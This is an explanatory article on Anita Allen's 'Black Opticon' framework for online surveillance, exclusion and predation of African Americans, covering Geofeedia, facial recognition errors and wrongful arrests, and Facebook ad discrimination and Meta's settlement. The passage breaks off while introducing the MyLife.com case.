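# Anita L. Allen's "Black Opticon": surveillance, exclusion and predation of African Americans online

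## What Allen argues and where the framework comes from

The Black Opticon is a term for three connected harms that African Americans face online: police and companies watch them too much, businesses shut them out of opportunities, and fraudsters single them out. Anita L. Allen, a professor of law and philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, coined the term in *Dismantling the “Black Opticon”* (2022), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*. She argues that race-neutral privacy law, which protects everyone in the same general terms, will not end these harms. She also proposes the African American Online Equity Agenda, a set of five tests for judging whether a privacy law would reduce them.

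Allen had written about privacy for more than thirty years before she made Black Americans her main subject. Her book *Uneasy Access* (1988) is about women's privacy and treats sexual harassment as an invasion of it. In *Unpopular Privacy* (2011), she defended laws that protect people's privacy even when they do not want it protected.

Allen turned to race and privacy in 2020, when the International Association of Privacy Professionals asked her to give its board a workshop on “Privacy Through the Lens of Race” after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. She told the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast *Common Law* (season 4, episode 13) that she had never spoken on the theme and realized how unprepared she was. She put together a talk, “became obsessed”, and built a course on the subject for law students at Penn. The Yale journal then invited her to contribute to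 a series on the governance of online platforms, and she wrote the essay for it. She said she wanted a single term for the different kinds of discrimination involved because she had trouble summarizing them for people.

### The three parts

Allen borrowed the names of two of the parts and made up the third.

The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. The philosopher Michel Foucault later treated it as a model of how some people hold power over others by observing them. Allen uses the word for discriminatory oversurveillance. In an everyday case, someone posts a picture from a street protest, and the post and the person's location then reach the police. Allen does not object to all surveillance. In a February 2022 lecture, which became the Penn Program on Regulation's podcast episode *Racial Equity and Data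 Privacy*, she gave the example of cameras in public housing, which can deter crime and help the police solve it but can also intrude too far on residents.

The term "ban-opticon" comes from the French scholar Didier Bigo, who used it for surveillance that sorts people in order to keep some of them out. Allen uses it to mean discriminatory exclusion from opportunities. For example, a landlord might advertise an apartment on Facebook but set up the advertisement so that Black users never see it. Those users are excluded without being refused, because they never learn that the apartment exists.

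Allen herself coined the term "con-opticon", from "con job", for discriminatory predation, the use of personal data to draw people into scams and exploitative deals. A lender might learn that a Black customer has trouble getting credit and send her offers of payday loans at very high interest. Allen's other examples include pyramid schemes and magazine subscriptions that never arrive.

Allen regards exclusion, which keeps people out of a deal, as closely related to predation, which pulls them into one, because both start with data that picks out Black people. They can also reinforce each other. For example, someone whom ordinary lenders have turned away is a better prospect for an expensive loan. In her account, surveillance, exclusion and predation all involve the wrong kind of attention. Her essay is about African Americans, but she adds that other historically enslaved and subordinated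 groups share some of the predicament.

### The argument, step by step

Allen's argument starts with how easily a business can know or guess that someone is Black, which it must do before it can exclude her for being Black. The 1951 Atlanta City Directory marked Black residents with a "c" for "colored". It also listed street addresses and employment, from which a reader could often infer race in a segregated city. White-only businesses could use the directory to avoid soliciting Black customers, and neither law nor good manners kept the information private. People can still infer race from addresses and many names. Data that allow this inference are called racial proxies, and because of them, deleting the "race" column from a database does little to hide anyone's race.

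Allen's second claim, also factual, is that governments, companies and fraudsters use such data to watch, exclude and exploit Black people. She illustrates each harm with one main case: police use of protesters' social media data through the company Geofeedia, housing advertisements on Facebook, and the federal lawsuit against the background-report site MyLife.com. Three cases can show that these harms happen, but the argument needs wider evidence to show how often they happen, and how much more often to Black people than to others.

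Some of the harm is unintended. Lawyers speak of disparate impact when a practice that seems neutral harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. A landlord who tells an advertising system to hide an apartment from Black users discriminates on purpose, but an insurer whose software flags more claims from Black neighborhoods may not intend to, even though the homeowners still wait longer for their money. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a federal case in Illinois, the plaintiffs alleged that the insurer's automated claims system scrutinized Black homeowners' claims more than white homeowners' claims, and that this disparate impact violated the Fair Housing Act. The idea is especially important online because a program can produce a racial pattern from proxies such as addresses and names without ever receiving race as an input. Allen's word "discriminatory" covers both deliberate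 and unintended harm.

In the third step, Allen moves from facts to the moral and legal claim that using personal data to discriminate is a privacy wrong as well as a civil-rights wrong. She reasons that people have a privacy interest at stake whenever a company collects their data for one purpose and then uses or shares it for another without telling them or getting their consent. For example, a customer who enters her address to receive a parcel has not agreed to let the company use it to infer her race. Allen finds a precedent in the 1970s, when policymakers seeking fair lending linked it to consumers' rights to withhold information, limit its sharing and correct their credit records.

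Allen thinks people who hand over their data may still care about it. Phones and services with strong protection cost more, privacy policies are long and technical, and leaving a platform can mean losing touch with friends. Staying offline is also hard for people who look for housing, jobs and loans on the internet. Allen notes that African Americans accounted for nearly a tenth of Amazon's US retail spending in 2020, although roughly 30 percent of Black homes lacked high-speed internet. She also gives consent less weight than many privacy lawyers do. In the University of Virginia School of Law interview, she compared core privacy to freedom, which nobody may give up by selling herself into slavery, and said she would rather give everyone basic protections than let people opt in and out of them.

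If a landlord hides an apartment from Black users, the obvious wrong is race discrimination, which housing law already forbids. Calling it a privacy violation too has a practical use, even if it may seem to add only a second label. Civil-rights law mostly governs how a business treats a tenant, a borrower or a job applicant, while data-protection law can also govern the earlier collection and sale of data.

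Fourth, Allen accepts that reforms meant for everybody help Black Americans, but only as far as Black interests coincide with everyone else's. Sometimes these interests conflict. In her Penn Program on Regulation lecture, she said that high-tech surveillance of Black men may address the majority's worry about crime while violating those men's claim to freedom from racist control. Some privacy writers also offer the seemingly neutral advice that people protect themselves by feeding false information into data systems. In *Is Privacy Really a Civil Right?*, Allen and Christopher Muhawe (2025) warn that this could backfire for a Black person, whom others may already stereotype as dishonest.

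This step is partly empirical, and scholars dispute it. The law professor Lior Strahilevitz has argued that African Americans may be better off with less privacy in one respect, because employers who can see criminal records have less reason to treat race as a stand-in for criminality. Allen disagrees, but she accepts that lawmakers have to ask whether each proposed protection would leave Black people worse off, which a general case for more privacy would not settle.

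Allen therefore concludes that reform must be race-conscious, meaning that the law should name racial disadvantage and aim to reduce it. She would also keep general protections, and calls the combination “policymaking for all and policymaking for some”. In the interview she gave a medical example. American law already forbids doctors to film or abuse patients under cover of an examination, but the law is gender-neutral and women are far more often the victims, so she might recommend rules aimed at abuse in gynecology. Similarly, a rule about advertising on Facebook could name the groups most exposed to discrimination, including African Americans, Hispanics, and elderly and disabled people.

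Race-conscious law, in this sense, does not hide race. Allen opposed a 2003 California ballot initiative that would have stopped public institutions from collecting data on race, partly because officials need such data to direct services to the people who need them. She has the same worry about newer privacy laws that restrict the processing of racial data.

The conclusion is a moral and legal judgment, but it also includes a prediction that a law works better when it names the people it should protect. The medical example makes this prediction plausible but doesn't test it. A general law with a strong ban on disparate impact and a determined enforcer might do as much for Black Americans, and someone who accepts every earlier step of the argument could still prefer the general law.

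### Earlier work on race and surveillance

Allen does not claim to have discovered the harms themselves. Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which launched modern privacy scholarship in the United States, defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. It reported that private segregationist groups in the South were spying electronically on Black and white supporters of integration. Westin also saw a difficulty that persists today. As Allen and Muhawe recount, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 required the government to collect more personal data, including the race of employees and pupils, because officials could not otherwise check for discrimination.

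In *The Assault on Privacy* (1971), Arthur R. Miller discussed political surveillance as a problem for African Americans. He also criticized psychological tests that asked invasive questions and kept some minority applicants out of jobs and schools, so the book is also a forerunner of Allen's account of exclusion. A year later, the lawyer Michael F. Mayer condemned the illegal wiretapping of Martin Luther King Jr. and wrote a short chapter on the oversurveillance of poor people who depended on public housing and benefits.

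These authors mentioned Black Americans in books about privacy in general. Oscar H. Gandy, an African American scholar of information policy, came closer to Allen's subject in *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), where he described how organizations use consumer databases to sort people into categories and then discriminate among them. As his title suggests, Gandy treated watching and sorting as one process, which Allen divides into the panopticon and the ban-opticon. Her distinction is still useful to lawyers, because police tracking of a protest and a biased housing advertisement probably need different remedies.

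Allen takes the idea of "racializing surveillance" from Simone Browne, the author of *Dark Matters* (2015). Browne uses the term for surveillance that works as "a technology of social control" by producing norms about race and defining who is in or out of place. She traces it to slave traders, who branded captives with hot metal to identify and track them as property. Allen calls digital platforms racializing technologies in Browne's sense because online attention can help keep Black people in an old position of social and economic disadvantage. Allen's main additions to this literature are the con-opticon and a framework short enough for a legislator to use as a checklist.

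### The trouble with the metaphor

Some scholars reject the panopticon as a picture of modern data practices. The inmates of Bentham's prison know about its single watchtower, and they behave because the guard might be looking. Online, a great many companies gather data. Most people could not name these companies, and people don't adjust their behavior to watchers they have never heard of. Most of the companies want to predict what people will do and make money from the predictions, not to discipline anyone. A lawmaker who has the prison in mind may look for one powerful watcher and miss the trade in data.

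Allen acknowledges the criticism but replies that the Black Opticon is a “useful, novel rubric” for the several ways in which people direct harmful attention at African Americans and their data. She defends the term as a way of classifying harms and does not rebut the critics' account of how data systems work. She probably does not have to, because the ban-opticon and the con-opticon already cover much of the sorting and selling that the prison image leaves out. The prison image also fits some cases quite well. Police who use facial recognition on a crowd are literally watching people, and protesters who know about it may stay at home.

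### Is privacy a civil right?

Allen's claim that discriminatory data use is both a privacy wrong and a civil-rights wrong does not settle how privacy rights and civil rights are related. She returned to the question with Muhawe, a postdoctoral fellow at Penn, when many scholars and advocacy groups had begun calling privacy a civil right. Allen and Muhawe share that movement's aims but doubt some of its historical claims and are largely skeptical about its prospects.

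They argue that privacy and civil rights are linked in three ways. First, privacy rights protect civil rights. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court let the country's leading civil-rights organization keep its membership list from a hostile state, when members who were exposed could lose their jobs or be killed. Second, civil rights protect privacy, since fair housing and fair employment give people the material conditions for an intimate life. Third, privacy rights are civil rights in an aspirational sense: they are moral and human rights that the law ought to secure so that everyone can live well and take part in civic life.

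The third sense is the boldest, and existing American law gives it little support. The core civil-rights statutes cover areas such as voting, housing, employment and public accommodations, and none establishes privacy as a civil right. Civil-rights leaders seldom described it as one. King lived under constant FBI surveillance but did not take up information privacy as a cause. Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, at first urged the NAACP to obey the order to hand over its list. Allen and Muhawe conclude that privacy is not yet a civil right in positive law, the law on the books, though legislators could make it one.

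Courts and officials have also used privacy against Black and Hispanic people. In *State v. Mann* (1829) a North Carolina court shielded a man who had shot an enslaved woman, and it treated slaveholders' violence as a private matter to be kept from public view. In the 1970s Puerto Rican and other Hispanic pupils on Long Island sued their school district for failing to meet their needs in learning English. Officials cited a student-privacy statute to justify withholding records the pupils wanted as evidence, but the court sided with the pupils. Cases like these are evidence against assuming that more privacy always brings more equality, and they support Allen's demand that lawmakers check how a privacy rule affects the people it is meant to help.

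Allen and Muhawe then find that the new pairing of privacy and civil rights has achieved very little. By February 2025 nineteen states had consumer privacy laws, but none had exemplary protection against discrimination. The non-discrimination section of California's law, for example, only stops a business from penalizing customers who use their rights under that same law. In Congress, a 2022 bill with a broad ban on discriminatory data use stalled, and in 2024 House members stripped similar provisions from its successor. President Biden's 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence had a section on equity and civil rights, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In Brazil, a 2014 law whose title translates as “Civil Rights Framework for the Internet” did not restrain facial recognition, despite widespread concern about racial discrimination.

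Allen and Muhawe allow that it may be too soon to judge some of these measures. But they conclude, more bluntly than Allen does anywhere in the 2022 essay, that without the political will to tackle discrimination, “no variety of purely legal civil rights discourse strategy promises success”. They suggest that it might be easier in practice to apply existing civil-rights laws to privacy harms than to establish privacy as a new civil right with its own law.

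## Surveillance: Geofeedia and police facial recognition

Allen's main example of oversurveillance is Geofeedia, a Chicago company that let police search social media by location. An officer could draw a boundary on a map and read what people inside it were posting, without guessing which words or hashtags they might use. The software could also send alerts and track a chosen user. By June 2016, the company was telling police it worked with more than 500 law-enforcement and public-safety agencies.

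The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) discovered where Geofeedia got its data by requesting records from 63 law-enforcement agencies in California. Matt Cagle, one of its lawyers, published the findings in *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product* (2016). Instagram supplied a stream of public posts, including any locations users had attached. Facebook supplied a ranked feed of public posts about a chosen topic, event or place, through a service meant for media companies and brands. Twitter, through a subsidiary, let Geofeedia search its database of public tweets. The platforms' terms prohibited outsiders from copying posts in bulk with automated tools, but Geofeedia did not need to do this because it had developer access. Allen adds that nine other platforms also supplied data, though Cagle describes only these three arrangements.

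Facebook and Instagram ended Geofeedia's access on September 19, 2016, after the ACLU told them what it had found. Twitter already had a rule against selling user data for surveillance, and in February it had added stricter terms to Geofeedia's contract. In July, Geofeedia was still advertising its product as a way to monitor protests. Twitter suspended its access on October 11, the day the ACLU published its findings. Geofeedia replied that its policies protected free speech and barred customers from inappropriately identifying people by race, religion or political belief.

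### What happened in Baltimore

Freddie Gray, a Black man, died in police custody in Baltimore in April 2015, and large protests followed. Most of what the ACLU's records show about the police response comes from a "case study" that Geofeedia wrote to promote its product. It covers the Baltimore County police, who were helping in the city, rather than the city's own force. According to Technical.ly's *Police worked with social media company to track protestors during unrest* (2016), the county had renewed its Geofeedia contract a week earlier. Geofeedia offered to draw perimeters around key locations and send alerts to a county detective, Andrew Vaccaro, who credited the monitoring with helping police stop high-school students carrying rocks and bottles.

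The Washington Times (2016) quoted the case study's account of officers running photos from social media through facial recognition technology “to discover rioters with outstanding warrants and arrest them directly ...”. Someone who joined a protest could therefore be jailed over an unrelated matter.

Allen writes that Baltimore police reportedly used the software to arrest peaceful protesters with outstanding warrants. She adds that they deliberately focused arrests in Sandtown-Winchester, the majority-Black neighborhood where officers had seized Gray. Geofeedia calls the people "rioters" in its case study. Because the case study is a sales document, it is good evidence of what the company was selling but weaker evidence that the arrests happened as described, and it can't establish whether the people were peaceful. David Rocah, an ACLU lawyer in Maryland, was also cautious, telling CBS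 News, "If that's true, that's appalling and terrifying."

### A privacy wrong and a racial one

Allen objects to police searches of these public posts on grounds of purpose and consent. Although a protester who tags a picture with its location presumably wants people to see it, and a police officer can look too, people posted to talk to one another, and the platforms passed the posts on for police to search without telling users or asking their permission. The records support her on this point, since Twitter's own rules forbade such use and Facebook had built its feed for other customers. Scale also matters. An officer learns little from one post, but police can identify people in a crowd by combining facial recognition with a live map of all the posts from a neighborhood.

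The racial part of Allen's claim is about where police used the software and on whom. A Geofeedia representative boasted to police that the company had “covered Ferguson/Mike Brown nationally with great success”, a reference to the protests after a Missouri police officer killed Michael Brown, a Black teenager, in 2014. The company was clearly selling the ability to watch protests about police violence against Black people. The Geofeedia records make unequal surveillance plausible but do not measure it. Cagle does not compare this monitoring with that of mostly white crowds, and he claims only that such tools “can disproportionately impact communities of color”.

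Allen also notes that the FBI was a Geofeedia client, and that an FBI report made a "Black Identity Extremist" movement a target of surveillance. She writes that the FBI defined the label so loosely that it could cover an activist who merely protested police brutality. But the report dates from August 2017, after the platforms had cut Geofeedia off, so it is better evidence of how the FBI regarded Black activists than of what it did with Geofeedia.

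*Surveillance of Black Lives as Injury-in-Fact* (Strong, 2022) explains that many court challenges to government surveillance fail because the plaintiffs lack standing, which requires them to show a real injury. Consumer privacy statutes may not help either. Virginia's, for example, exempts the police.

### How a face search becomes an arrest

Police now use facial recognition well beyond protests, and researchers have measured its errors by race, which nobody did for Geofeedia. Police usually start with a picture of an unknown suspect, called the probe image, often from a security camera. The software scores how similar the face is to each one in a database, such as a collection of mugshots, and lists the most similar faces in order.

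This list doesn't identify the suspect, so someone has to check the candidates. If the suspect isn't in the database, the software still lists the people who look most like him, unless police have set a threshold, a minimum score that a face must reach to appear. British police make about 25,000 searches a month, and according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator and an investigating officer must both review the results and look for other evidence before they act.

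When police use facial recognition badly, a false match can lead to an arrest. In Detroit, police ran gas-station video of a carjacking through facial recognition and put a file photo of Porcha Woodruff in a lineup, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Woodruff still spent 11 hours in detention. Such a lineup is not quite independent confirmation, because the software has already chosen someone who resembles the suspect. A judge dismissed Woodruff's suit against the officer in August 2025, finding that her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

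A judge may sign an arrest warrant without knowing that police used facial recognition to identify the suspect. Georgia police arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, for a theft he had not committed. The supporting affidavit cited “a credible source” and never mentioned facial recognition, as Biometric Update reports in *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The sheriff's office had also obtained and then withdrawn warrants against two other people for the same theft.

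Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's, though he said he was more than 300 miles away at the time. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who sought the warrant did not disclose that the probe image was of poor quality or that a license-plate search had found no trace of Dillon's vehicles in the county.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled on a similar omission. A man had tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, and Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition. The software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Police jailed Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank.

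Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on “nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI”, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage of the case. Qualified immunity protects officials from suits unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the facts.

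The principle protects people of every race in the same way, so it is the kind of race-neutral remedy Allen considers useful but insufficient. It may also be easy to satisfy. An officer who adds a lineup, as in Detroit, can point to some corroboration, even if the witness has only noticed the same resemblance that the software detected.

### Error rates by race

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures false matches separately for each algorithm. The test behind NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results updated in March 2025, compares good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to allow three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then calculates how much the rate differs between groups, such as how much higher it is for people born in East Africa than for people born in Eastern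 Europe. NIST has no single error rate for Black Americans because the gap varies by algorithm and the test uses birthplace instead of race. The gaps can appear even with excellent photos, possibly because developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups.

For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a system that police were using. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers, of whom 111 were Black, 98 Asian and 168 white, and searched for their faces among about 180,000 police photos, which showed equal numbers of Black, Asian and white people. When a volunteer's photo was in the database and the researchers set no threshold, the software, made by the company Cognitec, ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

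The racial gap appeared in another 3,914 searches. These were for volunteers whose photos were not in the database, so any face the software returned was a false match. The table shows how often the software returned a false match.

| Threshold | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
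| 0.70 | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the error rate was 5.5 percent for Black volunteers overall, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 0.04 percent for white volunteers. Nearly all of the gap between Black and white volunteers came from women. These errors put at risk the people in the database whom the software wrongly lists, not the volunteers, and most of those people share the race and sex of the person police are looking for.

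Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the software missed more of the people who were in the database. It found 87 percent of the Black volunteers, 91 percent of the white volunteers and 98 percent of the Asian volunteers.

Better software eliminated this trade-off, at least in the laboratory. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the intended replacement found every volunteer who was in the database and returned no false matches for any group, across a range of thresholds. But the volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well posed, so police would probably get worse results from security footage.

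Reducing errors also depends on police being willing to use more accurate systems. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that British forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

### The known wrongful arrests

Public counts of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States differ. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes one woman's case and lists at least thirteen other people, for a total of at least fourteen. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine as of March 2026. The true number is probably higher, because a suspect like Reid may never learn that police used facial recognition.

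The ACLU's list does not record race, but the people in the best-known early cases, including Robert Williams, Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Woodruff, are Black. Osorio's lawsuit describes both him and the suspect as Black men, according to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026). Some more recent plaintiffs are white, though.

Their cases show that a false match and a careless investigation can put anyone in jail, but not that everyone runs the same risk. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many searches police make for suspects of each race and how many of these lead to a false arrest, which a list of fourteen people does not show.

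The early run of Black plaintiffs does not prove that the software was biased, because police may have searched for Black suspects more often. The British laboratory estimated how the mix of people searched for affects who is falsely matched. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 percent of the top-ranked false matches when the researchers weighted searches equally across groups, but 9 percent when they adjusted the searches to match British arrests, few of which are of women.

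Under that adjustment, Black men and women made up 25 percent of the top-ranked false matches, but only about 10 percent of the arrests and 4 percent of the population of England and Wales. The exact share depends on the test's balanced database, but the result suggests that biased software and unequal policing can add to each other.

### Accurate surveillance aimed unevenly

Better software can reduce errors that disproportionately affect Black people, but it can't correct a decision to watch them more. It may make that decision more attractive by making surveillance more reliable. In the Baltimore case study, the people police pulled from the crowd had supposedly been identified correctly.

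London's live cameras compare passing faces with a police watchlist. In 2024–25, 2,067 of their 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. That is an excellent record, but it does not show whether police chose fairly where to put the cameras or whom to put on the watchlist.

*Black Lives Monitored* (Arnett, 2023) describes how dozens of New York police officers converged on the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black activist, in August 2020, while a drone hovered outside his window. Nobody had mistaken Ingram for someone else, so a more accurate facial recognition algorithm would not have helped him.

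Allen accepts some surveillance. She gives the example of cameras in public housing, which residents may want because they are the people a burglar would rob. She objects that “wrongful discrimination and bias persistently focus panoptic surveillance on African Americans”. By that standard, it is probably acceptable for police to check a lobby camera after a robbery, but not to use it to keep track of tenants' visitors, even if they identify the visitors accurately. The example leaves open how long a housing authority should keep the recordings and when police may run the faces in them through a database.

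## Exclusion and predation: Facebook ads, name-based ads and MyLife.com

Allen calls predation the flip side of exclusion, and both depend on how well a company can tell which of its users are Black.

### What a name gives away

A business no longer needs the "c" in the old Atlanta directory to identify African Americans, because a first name may be enough. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched for her own name online and saw an ad that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records about individuals but had no arrest record for her.

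For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney took 63 first names given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies, and found 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. In the fall of 2012 she searched for each full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, where Google also supplied ads, and recorded the ads that appeared.

On Reuters.com, 60 percent of Instant Checkmate's ads for Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48 percent for white-identifying names. On Google.com, 92 percent of its ads for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80 percent for white-identifying names. The company's ads also appeared more often on Google.com for Black-identifying names, 366 times compared with 66 for white-identifying names. The wording of the ads did not depend on whether anyone with the name had an arrest record. Searches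 for three women named Jill brought up neutral ads, although the company had arrest records under all three names. Some names did not fit the racial pattern, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew "arrest" ads 81 percent of the time on Reuters.com.

Allen cites Sweeney's study as an example of biased machine learning, which is a plausible explanation, but Sweeney did not establish the cause. Google let an advertiser submit several versions of an ad, and its software gradually showed the version that got the most clicks more often. If people clicked on "Arrested?" more often when the name sounded Black, the software would show it more often with those names, even if Instant Checkmate had supplied the same versions for every name. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it gave Google the same text for groups of last names.

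An employer who looks up a job applicant may see such an ad and become suspicious of her. Sweeney did not test whether anyone lost a job this way, so her study is evidence of unequal suspicion and only indirect evidence of exclusion.

### Facebook's racial categories

Facebook inferred an "ethnic affinity" for users from what they liked, posted and read, without asking their race. It let advertisers include or exclude people in the African American, Asian American and Hispanic groups. A small company selling Black hair products could use this to find customers, but a landlord could also use it to avoid Black tenants.

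In 2016 the news organization ProPublica bought housing ads that excluded some of these groups, as The Markup recounts in *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021). That November, Facebook said it would no longer let advertisers use ethnicity to target or hide ads for housing, jobs or credit, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016).

When ProPublica tried again a year later, Facebook approved housing ads that excluded Black people, Jews and people from Argentina, within minutes according to Gizmodo. ProPublica also excluded people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook blamed a technical failure. It then temporarily stopped all advertisers from excluding racial groups, as reported in Fortune's *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017).

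In a later test, ProPublica and several fair-housing groups could no longer exclude Facebook users by race. But they could still use a proxy for race by excluding people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network.

Removing Telemundo as well would not have solved the problem, because almost anything people do online can be a clue to their race. In *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024) studied the affinity groups using ads they bought in August 2017, when Facebook still offered the groups. For a week they ran identical-looking ads for a federal careers website, aimed at people in their twenties in different affinity groups. The ads reached more than 531,000 people across 192 media markets, the local areas for which Facebook reported results.

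Ads for the African American affinity group reached more people in markets with larger Black populations, so Facebook's guesses followed race closely. Some of the pages that predicted membership were obvious, such as Black Entertainment Television and the hair-care brand WaveBuilder, but others, such as Irish Spring soap and the sportswear chain Champs Sports, were not. A regulator might think to stop landlords from excluding fans of Black Entertainment Television from their ads, but probably wouldn't think to protect fans of Irish Spring. Matthew and colleagues conclude that racial proxies are hard to remove from such data.

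The guesses were also systematically wrong. Facebook's estimate of its young African American audience was 34 percent larger than the Black population of that age in states where slavery was legal in 1861, and 12 percent smaller elsewhere. The likely reason is that where Black people make up a larger share of the population, they follow more distinctive pages, which makes them easier for the software to identify, though the researchers could not test this directly. In the former slave states, the label probably also included people who were not Black.

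These errors would not have protected most Black users from a landlord who excluded the whole group, but they make it harder to check for discrimination. An auditor who relies on the same guesses may miss a racial gap or find one that doesn't exist. This supports Allen's worry about laws that restrict the collection of racial data.

### Who actually sees the ad

A landlord may want every renter in town to see a Facebook ad for an apartment, but the landlord's targeting only determines who is eligible to see it. Facebook's delivery software then selects who in that audience is shown the ad, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

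Each time someone uses Facebook, the software holds an auction among the ads that person is eligible to see. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the person will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants, then adds a score for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total wins. If the software estimates from past behavior that Black users are less likely to click on an apartment ad, fewer of them will see it, even though no one has selected the audience by race.

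In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act, and the case went to the Justice Department. The department sued the company, by then renamed Meta, on June 21, 2022, and filed a settlement the same day. The suit covered both ad targeting and ad delivery. Meta denied wrongdoing, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). Facebook had long argued that advertisers, not the company, were responsible for obeying civil-rights law. That defense is weaker for delivery, because advertisers do not control it.

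Meta agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that directly describe or relate to race and other protected characteristics. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The penalty was trivial for Meta. A more important term required the company to build a system it calls the Variance Reduction System.

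The system compares the racial makeup of the eligible audience with that of the people who see the ad, and raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer. The gap between them, called the variance, is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions (the times it appears on a screen). Suppose Black users make up 30 percent of the eligible audience but get 20 percent of the impressions, while white users make up 70 percent and get 80 percent. Each group's share differs by 10 points, so the variance is half of 20, or 10 percent. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 81 percent must have a racial variance of 10 percent or less. Separate targets apply to sex and to ads with fewer impressions.

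To apply the remedy, Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes, the same kind of racial proxies that make exclusion possible. The remedy is also an example of the race-conscious approach Allen wants, although the law behind it protects people of every race.

### How well the remedy works

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which turned the system on, and once without the label. They used ads for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services instead of real housing ads, which Meta requires advertisers to label. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. In 15 of those pairs, the variance with the system was below 5 percent.

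This is strong evidence that Meta can reduce racial skew when a settlement requires it to. But the ads also reached about 10 percent fewer people on average and cost about 12 percent more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Renters are poorly served by equality that comes from showing an ad to fewer people of every race. The lost reach was also avoidable, since a simpler method that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

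The settlement has gaps. It counts impressions instead of people, so an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no gender variance. It also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. Using political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could exempt 79 percent of impressions by leaving out the largest 19 percent of ads, though they do not show that Meta has done this.

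Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to have much less effect. The hair-product ad's audience was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system, 55 to 60 percent when the researchers labeled it as a job or credit ad, and 43 to 44 percent when they labeled it as a housing ad.

Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, verified that Meta met its housing targets from May to August 2024, though it worked from data that Meta supplied. The court was to oversee the settlement through June 27, 2026, according to Public Citizen. Unless that period was extended, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's targets, but it must still comply with the Fair Housing Act.

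Software can also exclude renters after they apply for an apartment. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Black renters with housing vouchers alleged that a tenant-screening score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because it relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers. A federal judge in Massachusetts let their fair-housing claim proceed in 2023, even though landlords made the final decisions. SafeRent settled the next year for about $2.3 million without admitting fault.

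### MyLife.com

Allen's main example of predation is MyLife.com, which sold profiles of people for uses such as screening tenants, borrowers and job applicants. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that it used false and unverified information about people's backgrounds, including criminal histories, to draw customers into subscriptions that renewed automatically.

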